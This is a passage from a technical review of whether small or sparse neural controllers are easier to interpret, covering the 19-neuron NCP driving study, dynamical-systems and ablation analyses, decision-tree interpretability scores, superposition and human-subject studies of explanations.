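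The NCP's size advantage depends on whether one counts the control network alone or the whole system. Yuan (2020), reporting for the news site Synced, wrote that the control network was 970 times sparser than the LSTM and 241 times sparser than the CT-RNN. The ratios calculated from Hasani's synapse counts are 97 and 24, so the published ratios look ten times too large. For the whole system, including the front end, the NCP version has 63 times fewer parameters than the CNN, but only 23% fewer than the LSTM version and 6% fewer than the CT-RNN version. The 19 neurons and their synapses account for 1.3% of the NCP system's parameters.

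### Reading roles off a map of the track

Hasani coloured a map of the track by each neuron's activity, as in the rover study. One interneuron is most active in left turns and another in right turns. One command neuron stays on along straight stretches and switches off in left turns, while another makes small corrections on straight road. Hasani also mapped each neuron's changing time constant and concluded from these maps that the motor neuron reacts more smoothly in turns.

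In IST Austria's 2020 press release *New Deep Learning Models*, Hasani said that the role of every cell in any driving decision could be identified, and that this was impossible for larger deep learning models.

There is little evidence for the "every single cell" claim. The dissertation describes the roles of five neurons, one of which is the motor neuron, whose activity is the steering output. It shows the other 14 on maps but doesn't describe what they do. The researchers judged the roles by looking at the maps. Hasani doesn't report that anyone else labelled the neurons independently, or that anyone tried to use the labels to predict how the car would steer somewhere new.

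The test route also allows other explanations. The car always drove the same loop in the same direction, so each left turn came at the same place on every lap, with much the same view. A neuron that responded to overhanging branches at those places could produce the same map as one that responded to left turns. Driving the loop in the opposite direction would help distinguish the two.

A direct test would be to hold the left-turn interneuron at its resting value and see whether the car goes wide in left turns but drives normally elsewhere. Hasani describes no such experiment on the driving controller, though the dissertation uses this kind of test, called ablation, on other trained recurrent networks. In that work, Hasani's method also identified individual LSTM neurons with informative behaviour, which counts against the claim that individual neurons can't be interpreted in larger networks.

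A small network would help most with ablation. The team could have switched off each of the 19 neurons in 19 runs and every pair in 171. An LSTM with 64 neurons would need 64 runs for single neurons and 2,016 for pairs. Pairs matter because two neurons can be redundant, in which case switching off either one alone changes nothing.

Hasani also used principal component analysis to find the mixture of neurons in each network whose activity varied most during a drive. That mixture accounts for 92% of the variation in the NCP, 83% in the CNN, 60% in the CT-RNN and 51% in the LSTM. Hasani takes the NCP's higher percentage as a sign that it learned the basic manoeuvres concisely.

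Two problems weaken these figures as support for the claim about individual cells. If one pattern accounts for 92% of the variation, much of the network's activity rises and falls together, and the "left-turn" and "right-turn" interneurons may be two ends of a single steering signal rather than parts with separate jobs. The ranking also does not follow size, since the CNN has 1,100 neurons in its final layers and comes second, ahead of both networks with 64.

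### The camera front end

The 19 neurons receive only 32 features, which convolutional layers compute from the image, and nobody has said what those features represent. With the image size and filter settings that Hasani lists, these layers compute about 160,000 neuron outputs per frame.

Suppose the car swerves left on a straight road because of a shadow. An engineer could trace the swerve from the motor neuron to an active interneuron, and from there to features 7 and 20, but could go no further without knowing what those features respond to. If the front end encoded the shadow as the edge of the road, the error occurred before any signal reached the 19 neurons that people can read. The engineer also could not tell whether those neurons had responded correctly, since that depends on what the features represented. The rover's controller did not have this problem because its inputs were position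 and heading, so its actions could be explained in terms a person understands.

The team's answer to this problem was attention maps, which highlight the parts of an image that a network responds to. Hasani used a method called VisualBackProp:

1. Average each convolutional layer's output over all its filters, which gives one grey picture per layer.
2. Enlarge the picture from the deepest layer to the size of the one before it, and multiply the two point by point.
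3. Repeat with each earlier layer until the picture is detailed enough to lay over the camera image.

A region is bright in these maps only if every layer responded there. In the NCP system, the bright region was mostly the road's horizon. The LSTM's front end responded to the roadsides, but its maps changed considerably with the lighting. The CNN's maps highlighted the roadsides but not the road itself.

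These maps give a rough idea of what the front end picks up, but their calculation uses only the convolutional layers. Replacing only the 19 neurons with a network that steered the opposite way would leave the map for any given image unchanged, so the maps cannot show which bright regions influence the steering, or how. Hasani calls the maps the network's learned causal structure, but testing that would require changing one region of the image, for instance by painting out the horizon, and measuring whether the steering changed. The noise experiment did alter the images, and the NCP system's maps changed least, but the noise covered the whole image, so the result does not isolate the effect of the horizon.

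It is also unclear whether the small control network made the maps steadier. The team trained the NCP's convolutional layers at a twentieth of the learning rate used for the other networks. It also took the NCP's weights from the 55th pass through the data, the CT-RNN's from the 34th and the LSTM's from the 12th. Either difference could affect what the convolutional layers learn to respond to.

### Deciding the roles before training

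Designers can avoid some of this guesswork by deciding in advance what each part does. *Growable and Interpretable Neural Control with Online Continual Learning for Autonomous Lifelong Locomotion Learning Machines* (Srisuchinnawong and Manoonpong, 2025) does this for a six-legged robot with 18 motors. Its controller is a grid in which each column is a ring of neurons that holds one skill, such as walking or climbing a slope, and each layer has one function, such as processing sensor readings, keeping track of the current action or sending motor commands. A neuron's position gives its role, so the neuron labelled C9 stands for the first action of the third skill.

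The robot learned several skills within an hour. When its sensor readings stop matching the controller's predictions, the controller adds a new column. The controller therefore grows with every skill, but its restricted structure still lets an engineer look up each neuron's role in the same way. The engineer can see from a neuron's label which action it belongs to, but must still examine the learned weights to find out how the legs actually move.

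### Recurrent controllers as dynamical systems

An analyst can study how the network's whole state moves over time instead of assigning a job to each neuron. Mathematicians have long described moving systems this way. A fixed point is a state the system stays in once it gets there. A limit cycle is a closed loop of states that the system repeats and returns to after a small push. A phase portrait is a chart of all the states, with arrows showing where each one leads.

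A network with a single neuron can settle to a fixed point or into a cycle, depending on its input. Suppose its next state is half its current state plus the input. With a constant input of 1, the state goes from 0 to 1, 1.5, 1.75 and so on towards a fixed point at 2. If the input alternates between 1 and 0, the state settles into a cycle between 4/3 and 2/3. It approaches the same cycle from any starting state, because each step halves the distance between any two trajectories.

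In *Unraveling the Hidden Dynamical Structure in Recurrent Neural Policies*, Li, Wu and colleagues (2026) looked for such cycles in trained controllers. Some navigated random 10-by-10 mazes while seeing only the 3-by-3 area around them. Others played video games with randomly generated levels. After each round, the program returned the controller to the start of the same maze or level without resetting its memory. The study covered three types of recurrent network and two training methods.

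After a few rounds, the controllers settled into a routine, and their memory traced the same closed loop each round. Li and colleagues then ran pairs of simulations that differed by a tiny disturbance and measured whether the gap between them grew or shrank. The gap shrank on average in trained networks, as it does around a limit cycle, and grew in untrained ones. In two games with many moving opponents or prey, the memory sometimes took much longer to settle after a disturbance.

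The toy example suggests that the cycles might reveal nothing about what the controller has learned, because a shrinking network with a repeating input always ends up in a cycle, and here the resets make the input repeat. To check, Li and colleagues started one network from 100,000 random memory states and replayed a recorded sequence of observations to it. Most of the resulting cycles would have led to different actions from the recorded ones, so they could not have continued in a real run. Only a small set produced the right actions, and the untrained networks had no such cycles.

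The group also used a statistical method that matches patterns in two sets of data to find the directions in the memory that correspond most closely to the route taken. They then gave a controller a memory in which these directions had the values for the best route and everything else was random. The controller typically settled on that route after about 50 steps, compared with about 250 without this change. When they randomised only the matched directions and kept the rest, the advantage disappeared. This is much better evidence about what a part of the memory does than a plot of its activity, because the researchers changed that part and the behaviour changed as predicted.

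None of these steps requires a small network, because the analyst works with a few directions through the memory, however many neurons contribute to them. The result is coarser, though, showing that the controller stores a route and recovers from disturbances but not what individual neurons do. The study also covers only tasks that keep returning to the start, and Li and colleagues note that controllers for continuous tasks may behave differently.

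### Testing pathways in a network of 3,609 neurons

Guan, Zhao and colleagues (2026) examined a much larger sparse controller, which makes a simulated humanoid robot walk, in *Humanoid Locomotion with a Fly-Inspired Recurrent Controller*. Its core has 3,609 recurrent neurons, about 190 times as many as the driving NCP, with fewer than 1% of the possible connections between them. The neurons carry labels such as "motor neuron" and "interneuron" from a catalogue of a fruit fly's nervous system. The controller receives information about the robot's body and the requested speed, and a separate branch processes depth-sensor readings.

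The controller completed 61 of 63 test walks over flat ground, slopes, stairs and rough terrain. Guan and colleagues then intervened on its main pathways. When they reset the core's memory to zero before every decision, the robot completed none of 21 walks, down from 19, and every run ended within 1.3 seconds. They also sampled 252 moments from the 21 walks with the memory left intact, replaced one input or memory at a time, and measured how much the controller's output changed. Removing the information about the body and the requested speed changed the output substantially, but replacing the depth readings did not change it at any of the 252 moments.

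The depth-sensor branch was inactive, with an output of zero in all 37,785 logged decisions, although the wiring diagram would suggest that the robot used the sensor to deal with stairs. The depth input was a constant placeholder during the walks, and the replacements were simple artificial patterns, so realistic depth images might still activate the branch. Resetting the memory removes both everything the network carries over from one step to the next and all the signals between its neurons, so the memory test cannot show which of them the robot needs.

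The number of neurons did not affect how much work these tests took, because the group intervened on a handful of pathways. It would matter if neurons were tested one by one. Switching off each neuron for a single 12-second walk would take about 12 hours of simulated time, which is manageable, but testing every pair in the same way would take 6.5 million walks. Mapping each neuron's activity has a similar limit, because someone has to look at all the maps. Having few neurons therefore helps with making a complete inventory of the parts, but helps much less with finding out which inputs and memories the controller relies on.

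### Whether small size made these controllers readable

The driving study shows that a network with 19 control neurons can steer a car and that the activity of some of those neurons follows the bends in the road. This one well-documented example is enough to show that neuron activity in a small controller can be matched to features of the road. Stronger tests might confirm the roles that Hasani proposed.

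Showing that small size made a controller easier to interpret requires comparing networks that differ in size and little else. The NCP differed from the LSTM in the number of neurons, the wiring, the neuron equation, the learning rates and the length of training, and any of these could have made its activity easier to interpret. Hasani's offline results suggest that wiring affects accuracy, since NCPs with fully random or complete wiring had squared errors of about 5.2, compared with 3.2 for the standard layout. Hasani doesn't compare how easy these networks were to interpret. Guan and colleagues likewise state that their humanoid results do not demonstrate an advantage from either the fly's wiring or the size of the network.

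A fair test would train NCPs of, say, 19, 64 and 256 neurons with the same front end and training schedule. People who did not know the expected answer would label the neurons, and the experimenters would then test the labels by switching neurons off. Wang, Xiao and colleagues, in *Measuring Interpretability of Neural Policies of Robots with Disentangled Representation*, instead compared NCPs with other networks of equal size, using a computed score rather than human judgement.

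## Computed measures of interpretability across controllers

A program can score thousands of controllers in the time a person needs to study a few. Wang and colleagues used computed scores to compare six architectures with about the same number of neurons, and Kohler and colleagues used them to compare controllers of many sizes and types. These scores are based on a controller's structure, so they don't measure what people understand about it.

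### Fitting a decision tree to each neuron

Wang and colleagues trained controllers for three simulated tasks: balancing a pendulum, driving a car from camera images and making the HalfCheetah run. The HalfCheetah is a flat, two-legged animal with six motors, and its controller receives 17 numbers about the body and joints. They used six architectures: a fully connected network without memory, two standard recurrent networks (GRU and LSTM), two continuous-time recurrent networks (ODE-RNN and CfC) and the NCP.

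For the HalfCheetah, each controller had the same front layer of 256 neurons, followed by about 20 neurons and then the 10 that the researchers examined. The LSTM effectively had 20 in that last group because it keeps two values per cell. The NCP had far fewer connections than the others. For example, each of its 20 interneurons fed only five of the ten command neurons.

The researchers then described each neuron in four steps:

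1. Run the trained controller and record the plant's state and the neuron's output at every step.
2. Fit a decision tree that predicts the neuron's output from the state. The tree can be at most three tests deep, and each leaf must cover at least 10% of the data.
3. Treat each route from the top of the tree to a leaf, called a decision path, as a rule that describes one situation.
4. Train a second tree to work backwards and infer the decision path from the neuron's output alone.

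One command neuron in a pendulum NCP has five such rules. Two cover the pendulum when it is turning anticlockwise or barely moving. The other three cover clockwise movement when the pendulum hangs to one side, is near upright, or hangs to the other side.

The group computed three scores from these trees. *Response variance* measures how much a neuron's output varies while the same rule applies, so lower is better. A neuron that always outputs 0.2 under one rule and 0.8 under another has a response variance of zero.

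The *mutual information gap* measures whether each rule has its own neuron. Mutual information is the amount, in bits, by which knowing one quantity reduces uncertainty about another. For each rule, the program finds the two neurons whose outputs give the most information about whether the rule applies. It subtracts the second-best neuron's information from the best neuron's, then divides the difference by the total uncertainty about the rule. A rule that applies half the time has one bit of uncertainty, so if the best neuron provides 0.6 bits and the second-best 0.2, the gap is (0.6 − 0.2) / 1 = 0.4.

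Information about some rules overlaps. For instance, a neuron that tracks fast forward movement also carries information about slow forward movement, because the two never occur together. Wang and colleagues subtract this overlap from the second-best neuron's information. They could only estimate a lower bound on the result, so the published gaps may be somewhat too large.

*Modularity* starts from the neuron instead of the rule. If a neuron provides I_k bits about rule k, and there are K rules in all, its score is

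1 − Σ I_k² / ((K − 1) · I_best²)

where I_best is its information about the rule it matches best and the sum runs over all the other rules. A neuron that is informative about only one rule scores 1.

### Results at equal size

The table gives the HalfCheetah results, averaged over five training runs per architecture.

| Architecture | Decision paths per neuron | Response variance | Mutual information gap | Modularity | Task reward |
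|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fully connected | 5.66 | 0.0187 | 0.182 | 0.962 | 5,187 |
| GRU | 5.78 | 0.0259 | 0.183 | 0.971 | 3,857 |
| LSTM | 5.62 | 0.0108 | 0.145 | 0.960 | 4,123 |
| ODE-RNN | 6.00 | 0.0210 | 0.188 | 0.970 | 3,473 |
| CfC | 5.94 | 0.0234 | 0.160 | 0.963 | 5,195 |
| NCP | 3.94 | 0.0107 | 0.216 | 0.979 | 5,823 |

The NCP differs most clearly from the other architectures in its number of decision paths. Its neurons averaged 3.94 paths, compared with 5.6 to 6.0 for the others, and the standard deviation between runs was 0.5 or less for all six architectures. The mutual information gap is weaker evidence, because the NCP's lead over the ODE-RNN (0.028) is smaller than its own standard deviation (0.042). The NCP and the LSTM are practically tied on response variance.

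The modularity scores are too close to the maximum to be very useful. Ten neurons with four to six rules each produce about 40 to 60 rules. A neuron that is equally informative about two of those rules and uninformative about the rest has two roles, yet it would score 0.974 with 40 rules and 0.983 with 60, which is as high as any score in the table.

Since the neuron counts are about equal, small size cannot explain the NCP's shorter rules. The most likely cause is sparse wiring. The NCP's unusual neuron equation could also explain them, but the CfC uses a closed-form version of the same kind of neuron with dense wiring, and it needed 5.94 paths. Wang and colleagues did not train a densely wired NCP, which would have tested the two explanations more directly.

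The NCPs also ran better and more consistently, with a reward standard deviation of 513, compared with 1,449 to 2,459 for the other architectures. A steady gait repeats the same few postures, which a shallow tree can describe easily, so part of the difference in paths may come from the gait rather than the wiring. Comparing only controllers with similar rewards would help rule this out.

The NCP's advantage was less consistent elsewhere. On the pendulum, it needed 3.45 paths per neuron, against 4.7 to 5.0 for the others. In the driving task, the GRU needed fewer paths than the NCP (3.88 against 4.12), though the NCP's mutual information gap was twice that of any other network. The group also repeated the pendulum analysis with different tree settings. The NCP had the largest gap in four of the five settings, but the fully connected network had a larger one when each leaf had to cover 20%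 of the data.

Wang and colleagues found that networks with larger gaps tended to have fewer and shorter rules, and took this as support for the score. The support is limited because the gaps and the rules come from the same trees.

They also scored a much larger network, a pre-trained Decision Transformer that controls the HalfCheetah, by examining 128 of its neurons. Its response variance (0.007) and modularity (0.981) were better than those of all six small architectures, and its gap (0.167) was in the middle of their range. So these scores do not favour small networks as such. But they are averages, so they do not reflect that a person would have 128 neurons to read instead of ten.

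### Neurons for gait and for falling

The trees also helped the researchers find out what individual neurons respond to. In one HalfCheetah NCP, the output of command neuron 7 rises and falls with the gait. Its tree uses the rear thigh's angle and the front shin's speed to separate the ground phase from the air phase, and the tree's outermost branches correspond to lift-off and touchdown.

Command neuron 3 is most active when the animal is about to lose its balance. One branch of its tree matches a foot touching down too early, and another matches a forward flip. To check these labels, Wang and colleagues measured the reward for forward movement in the steps after each branch became active. After the flip branch, the reward was 7.15 at the next step, compared with 5.36 at other times, but by the fourth step it had dropped to 5.00, compared with 6.66. That fits a body thrown forward and landing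 badly. After an early touchdown, the reward was lower than normal at first but higher by the fourth step, which looks more like a stumble than a fall. An engineer could use this neuron as a warning signal, although these measurements do not show what it contributes to the movement.

The group tested the driving NCP by switching off command neurons one at a time, a test that Hasani's account of the earlier 19-neuron driver does not include. The trees had suggested that three of the eight command neurons mattered little. Two of them mostly followed the car's speed, and the third responded to nothing the tree could identify. The car still completed at least 97% of the route with any one of these three switched off, but only 3% to 29% with any one of the other five off. The trees had therefore correctly identified which neurons the controller could do without. The test does not confirm the specific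 roles of the other five, since the car crashed whichever of them was missing.

### Time per decision and length of the program

Kohler and colleagues measured how hard it would be to work through a whole controller by hand. They produced about 40,000 small controllers by training them to imitate larger networks, most of them for simple control tasks and the rest for simulated robots and Atari games. The controllers belonged to four classes:

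- linear formulas
- decision trees that test one variable at a time
- "oblique" trees, whose tests combine several variables
- ReLU networks with two hidden layers of 2, 4, 8 or 16 neurons each

The group timed one decision and counted the program's bytes, as stand-ins for Lipton's two senses of simulatability.

Ordinary software would make both measures misleading. Machine-learning libraries compute a whole layer of a network as one optimised operation, so a network with 32 neurons can run almost as fast as one with four. Kohler and colleagues therefore rewrote every controller as plain Python, with each sum and comparison written out and run in turn, as in the nine-number Mountain Car controller. After this "unfolding", larger controllers scored worse, as expected, whereas before it controllers of the same class had scored nearly the same whatever their size.

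The two measures rank trees and networks in opposite orders. For example, a balanced tree with 128 leaves makes seven comparisons per decision, while a network with eight inputs, two hidden layers of four neurons and four outputs performs 64 multiplications. But reading the whole tree means going through 127 tests and 128 actions, while the network has only 64 weights and 12 biases. As with the tree of 1,023 tests, each decision skips most of the branches, but the skipped branches still take up space in the program.

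The best class of controller also depends on the task. In LunarLander, where the controller receives eight numbers and chooses between four actions, a network gave the best combination of reward and simplicity. In a version of Pong that supplies the positions of the objects as 20 numbers, a tree gave the best combination. Both results hold for either measure. Only fairly simple controllers solved Pong, and Kohler and colleagues suggest this may be because simplicity prevents overfitting. None of their controllers solved Seaquest, a game with 180 inputs.

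To find out what makes a task suitable for simple controllers, the group trained a statistical model to predict decision time and program size from properties of the task. The number of inputs was the most important property for both, accounting for 81% of the model's predictive importance for decision time and 36% for program size.

### Verification time among very small networks

Kohler and colleagues also tested whether these measures predict how long formal verification takes. For each task, they generated 500 queries, each to check whether any state in a randomly chosen range leads to an action in another randomly chosen range. They included only ReLU networks, because verifying trees requires different software and the times would not be comparable.

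Among very small ReLU networks, verification time rose roughly exponentially as the networks became slower to run or longer to read, so networks that were simpler by these measures were also quicker to verify.

The experiment covers only networks with 4 to 32 hidden neurons, whereas each ACAS Xu network has 300. Kohler and colleagues averaged only over queries for which the verifier proved that no such state exists, since that is the answer an engineer hopes for. This leaves out queries with a counterexample and any that the verifier could not finish. The set of proved queries can differ between networks, so the averages do not necessarily compare the same queries. Random queries may also be much easier or harder than real safety properties.

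### Pruning a tree after training

Another way to get a simple controller is to train a large tree and then cut it down. In *Interpretable reinforcement learning with decision-tree pruning*, Ringer and Tokic (2026) build on Kohler and colleagues' approach and measure interpretability by the number of leaves. They trained trees of up to 1,024 leaves to imitate neural networks, then tried three ways of pruning them: limiting the depth, removing splits where nearly all the training examples called for the same action, and removing the parts the controller used least.

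The third method worked best on most tasks. It runs the controller, counts the visits to each node, and removes a batch of the least-visited nodes. If the reward falls too far, it undoes the cut and tries again with half the batch, eventually finding the nodes that matter for the reward. After each cut, it merges neighbouring leaves that lead to the same action, which shortens the tree without changing its behaviour.

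On a version of LunarLander with continuous actions, this pruning reduced a tree from 1,024 leaves to 32. The average reward fell from 237 to 206, still above the 200 at which the task counts as solved. Intermediate trees with around 120 leaves averaged only 137 to 164, but rewards varied so much between runs that some of these differences may be due to chance. On CartPole, which involves balancing a pole on a cart, the last pruning step reduced the tree from eight leaves to six with no loss of performance.

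This kind of pruning targets rarely used branches, which make the program longer but add almost nothing to the average time per decision. It therefore improves Kohler and colleagues' measure of program length more than their measure of decision time, and mostly benefits someone reading the whole tree.

A rarely used branch may be the one that handles an emergency, and the reward check protects it only if the emergency comes up during the test runs and mishandling it noticeably lowers the average reward. An engineer could guard against this by also testing each cut on a set of dangerous starting states. Ringer and Tokic did not test their trees on people, and they acknowledge that the number of leaves may be a poor guide to readability if the tests in the tree are hard to understand.

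### When one neuron has several functions

Counting neurons or parameters assumes that each one does about the same amount of computation. Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022) showed in *Toy Models of Superposition* that a network can represent more features (properties of the input, such as a curve in an image) than it has neurons. They call this superposition, and it makes neurons respond to several unrelated features. A small network may therefore be harder to interpret than a larger one that has enough neurons to give each feature its own.

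One of their small networks stored five features in two dimensions by giving them directions 72 degrees apart, pointing from the centre of a regular pentagon to its corners. To read a feature, the network measures how far its current state extends in that feature's direction. If only one feature is active, with a value of 1, its reading is 1, but its two neighbours also have readings of about 0.31. Subtracting 0.31 and applying a ReLU removes these false readings.

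The method fails if two features that are not neighbours are active together. The inactive feature between them then gets a reading of 0.62, while the two active features get only 0.19 each. After the subtraction, the output shows the inactive feature and neither of the active ones. Superposition therefore works only if features are rarely active at the same time.

Elhage and colleagues also trained a network with 40 hidden neurons to compute the absolute values of 100 inputs. An exact solution needs two ReLUs per input, one for positive and one for negative values, so 40 neurons can handle only 20 inputs exactly. When all the inputs were always active, each neuron processed a single input. As the inputs became active less often, more neurons processed several, and when each input was active only once in a thousand cases, every neuron did.

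These were toy networks with artificial data, and Elhage and colleagues say it is very unclear which results carry over to real networks. In controllers, superposition should depend on the inputs. A position or a speed always has a value, so a controller that receives only a few such readings has little opportunity for superposition. Objects in a camera image, or situations such as the HalfCheetah's forward flip, are rare enough to share neurons.

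Shi, Han and colleagues (2026) tested controllers more directly in *Self-Confirming Superposition Traps in Reinforcement Learning*. They designed a task with two routes, each requiring the controller to respond to two of three features. Two of the features never occurred together on the worse route, so a controller that mostly took that route could store them in the same direction without losing reward. Those features did occur together on the better route, where the controller confused them and earned little reward, so it learned to keep avoiding that route.

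Of 100 controllers that had only two dimensions for storing features and initially preferred the worse route, only four learned to prefer the better one. With 64 dimensions and the same number of parameters, every controller did. Too few dimensions can therefore harm behaviour as well as readability, at least in a task designed to bring out the effect. Shi and colleagues also improved performance on standard tasks with methods based on this idea, but they note that those gains do not prove that superposition was the cause.

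A larger network does not guarantee one function per neuron either. *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (2026) points out that networks with spare capacity also contain neurons with several functions, and *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) warns that finding such neurons does not prove that superposition produced them.

### Many neurons with few connections

If crowding makes neurons hard to interpret, one remedy is to keep many neurons but remove connections. Gao, Rajaram and colleagues (2025) tried this at OpenAI in *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits*, using language models trained on Python code. During training, they repeatedly set all but the largest weights to zero, leaving about one weight in a thousand nonzero in the sparsest models.

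They then looked for the circuit behind each of 20 simple tasks, such as closing a string with the right kind of quotation mark. A circuit is the smallest set of parts that still does the task when everything else is frozen at its average value. Circuits in a sparse model were about 16 times smaller than those in an ordinary model that predicted code equally well. Making the models wider while keeping the number of non-zero weights fixed gave each neuron fewer connections, which made the circuits smaller and the models more capable.

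The researchers used one circuit to predict a mistake by the full model. The model averaged a signal for opening brackets over the preceding text to determine whether to close one bracket or two. A long list should dilute that average, and the full model did close long nested lists incorrectly. A correct prediction like this is better evidence that researchers understand a model than the small size of a circuit.

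Sparse training took 100 to 1,000 times as much computation as training an ordinary model of similar ability, and some neurons still had several functions. The extra computation might matter less for a controller with a few thousand weights.

In *Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable*, Marin-Llobet and Heimersheim (2026) tested whether single weights could be explained. They set one weight to zero, recorded where in a text the model's predictions changed, and had another language model write a short rule describing those places. A weight counted as explained only if the rule also worked on new text. In two sparse models, 15% and 9.6% of the non-zero weights passed, compared with 1.5% and 0.4% in two ordinary models. Most non-zero weights in the sparse models still had no short explanation.

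Language models are very different from controllers, and Kohler and colleagues did not measure the effect of sparsity. They suggest applying their measures to the controllers in Soligo, Ferraro and Boyle (2025), *Inducing, Detecting and Characterising Neural Modules*. Soligo and colleagues trained controllers with two hidden layers of 32 neurons to move through small grids, some of which had moving obstacles. They gave each neuron a position and penalised longer connections more heavily. After training, they removed the weakest weights.

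The networks split into separate groups of neurons, called modules, for movement along different axes. They lost 89% to 96.5% of their parameters, and their success rate fell by 11% to 13% in the two obstacle tasks and by about 1% in a task that involved finding the right key. Soligo and colleagues checked the modules by disabling them. In one network, disabling the module for vertical movement cut upward and downward moves by 95%.

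The same training exposed a flaw in a controller for Pong. The sparse network had kept strong connections to the position of the opponent's paddle, which follows the ball in this game. The controller used the paddle's position to track the ball, so it could fail against an opponent that played differently. Soligo and colleagues retrained it without that input, and it played almost as well. But they knew what to look for, because Delfosse and colleagues had already found the same flaw in other Pong controllers.

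## Experiments with people reading controllers

Someone who reads a controller may be able to predict its actions, feel that they understand it, or notice unsafe behaviour, but one of these does not guarantee another. For example, a reader of the Mountain Car controller could calculate any action and be satisfied with the summary "push in the direction of motion", yet miss the states where the controller does the opposite. Computed scores such as program length do not measure any of these results directly, so researchers have to test people.

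In *Fewer Than 1% of Explainable AI Papers Validate Explainability with Humans* (2025), Suh, Smith and colleagues found that only 128 (0.7%) of 18,254 papers on explainable or interpretable AI included a study with people. They used keywords to pick out likely studies, so they may have missed some. Kohler and colleagues mention the time and cost of such studies as a reason for using computed scores instead.

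### Longer rules and new concepts

Lage, Chen and colleagues (2019), in *An Evaluation of the Human-Interpretability of Explanation*, measured which properties of a set of if-then rules make it slow to use. They wrote the rules by hand so they could vary one property at a time. The rules covered which foods or medicines suit various aliens, a subject nobody knows anything about beforehand. Participants had to work out a recommendation from the rules, check a recommendation, or decide whether changing one fact would make a recommendation right or wrong.

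Lage and colleagues recruited 900 people online and analysed the 367 who passed the practice questions and did not pause for more than five minutes. The table shows how much each change increased the time people took to answer correctly.

| Change to the rules | Food rules | Medicine rules |
|---|---|---|
| One more line | 1.0 s | 1.2 s |
| One more item in each rule's conclusion | 1.6 s | 2.4 s |
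| One more concept | 5.9 s | 6.0 s |
| One more repetition of each condition | 0.9 s | 1.9 s |

A concept is a combination of conditions that recurs in the rules. For instance, a driving controller might define "closing fast" as "gap under 20 metres and speed difference over 5 metres per second". People took about 24 seconds longer with five concepts than with one, but only 8 or 9 seconds longer with ten lines than with two. They were 8 to 13 seconds faster when each rule spelled out the whole combination than when it used the concept's name. The effect of length was statistically significant (unlikely to be due to chance) for only one of the two subjects, and the effect of repetition was significant for neither.

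None of these changes significantly affected accuracy. The researchers had told participants to put accuracy before speed, so people probably dealt with harder rules by taking longer. People took about 9 to 21 seconds longer to answer questions about changing a fact than to work out a recommendation, and they got more of those questions wrong. Engineers looking for faults in a controller have to ask many questions of this kind.

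Participants also rated the rule sets that took them longer as harder to use. Lage and colleagues note that online workers earn more per hour when they finish quickly, which could partly explain these ratings. The largest rule sets had only ten lines plus definitions, so the experiment does not show how people would cope with hundreds of lines.

### Trees compared with neural networks

In *Interpretable Reinforcement Learning for Robotics and Continuous Control*, Paleja, Chen and colleagues (2023) tested people on their interpretable continuous control tree (ICCT), a type of learned controller. An ICCT is a decision tree with a short linear formula for each action at every leaf. Each test in the tree uses one input, and each formula uses only a few. In one ICCT for LunarLander, when the left leg is off the ground, the horizontal velocity is above −0.07 and the angular velocity is above 0,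 the main engine's thrust is 2.1 times the craft's angle plus 0.2, and the side engines' thrust is 9.8 times the angle minus 0.5.

Trees are hard to train by the usual method of adjusting weights in small steps, because a small change to a yes-or-no test often doesn't change the output. Earlier methods trained a "soft" tree, which blends the outputs of all its branches, and then converted it into an ordinary tree. The conversion could ruin the controller. Paleja, Niu and colleagues report in *Learning Interpretable, High-Performing Policies for Continuous Control* that soft trees with eight leaves averaged a score of 226 in LunarLander before conversion and −452 afterwards. An ICCT makes yes-or-no decisions throughout training and uses the soft version only to calculate how to adjust the weights, so people read the same tree that the training program optimised.

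In the user study, 34 people received a controller for simulated traffic and its current inputs, and had to calculate its two outputs. Each person did this three times with an ICCT drawn as a tree, three times with an ICCT written out in paragraphs, and three times with a neural network. They were more accurate with the tree than with the network (p < 0.05, meaning that chance alone would produce a difference this large less than 5% of the time). They were also faster with both forms of the ICCT than with the network, and rated both as more interpretable (p < 0.001). The tree and the paragraphs did not differ significantly on any of these measures. People were fastest and most accurate on their first attempt.

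These results support the claim that restricting the kind of computation makes individual decisions easier to work out by hand, probably because there is less arithmetic. An ICCT with four leaves, two actions and two inputs per formula needs two comparisons and four multiplications per decision, while a neural network normally uses all its weights for each one. The study did not compare small networks with large ones, so it provides no evidence on whether having fewer neurons helps.

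Paleja and colleagues also conclude that ICCTs are quicker to validate, but they measured how long people took to calculate an output. They suggest, but did not test, that an engineer could use the tree to detect anomalies.

### Preferring one explanation and predicting better with another

People can find the same controller easier or harder to predict depending on how it is explained. *Towards Reconciling Usability and Usefulness of Explainable AI Methodologies* (Tambwekar and Gombolay, 2023) tested explanations of a simulated self-driving car on 231 online participants. Each participant received one of four versions of the same decision tree: a diagram, text generated from a template, a simplified and indented text, or a short computer program. Participants watched four clips of the car on a motorway and predicted its next moves from five options, first without the explanation and then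 with it.

Tambwekar and Gombolay estimate that people with the diagram got 1.1 to 1.3 more of the four predictions right than people with either text. Yet participants rated the simplified text as more useful than the diagram, so choosing a format by user ratings would have led to one that helped them less. The simplified text did relatively better among people with little computer science experience. Only 46 participants reported having any such experience.

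People can also judge a controller well in familiar conditions and poorly elsewhere. In *InterPReT* (2026), members of the public trained driving controllers with either a new method or a baseline, with 17 people in each group. Participants rated the new method's controllers significantly higher on the track they had seen. On unseen tracks, the average ratings were 4.5 and 3.9, but the difference was not significant. *InterPReT* concludes that people noticed the better driving but could not identify why it carried over to new tracks. With groups this small, however, the experiment could easily have missed a moderate difference in ratings.

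### Transparent models and overlooked mistakes

Someone who can predict a model's output may still fail to notice when that output is wrong. Poursabzi-Sangdeh, Wortman Vaughan and colleagues studied this in *Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability* (2018). Across four experiments, a total of 3,800 people estimated the prices of New York flats with help from a linear model. Estimating prices is not a control task, but the model was about as simple as the Mountain Car controller.

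Some participants saw a model with two inputs, the number of bathrooms and the floor area, and others saw one with eight. Within each group, some could see the model's weights and others saw only its predictions. With one exception, the researchers chose flats for which both models predicted the same price, so that only the presentation differed.

In the first experiment, people who saw the two-input model with its weights were best at predicting its output, but they followed its advice no more closely than people who saw the eight-input model without its weights. Everyone would have done better on ordinary flats by accepting the model's predicted price.

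The model added $350,000 for every bathroom, so it badly overpriced a flat with one bedroom and three bathrooms. People who could see the weights corrected this mistake less than people who could not. A second experiment with lower prices gave the same result. For a less unusual flat, with two bathrooms, seeing the weights did not significantly change how far people moved from the model's price.

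Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues suggest that the extra numbers distracted people from the odd combination of rooms. Two further experiments fit this explanation. The effect did not appear when people estimated every price themselves before seeing the model, or when a message warned them that the flat was unusual.

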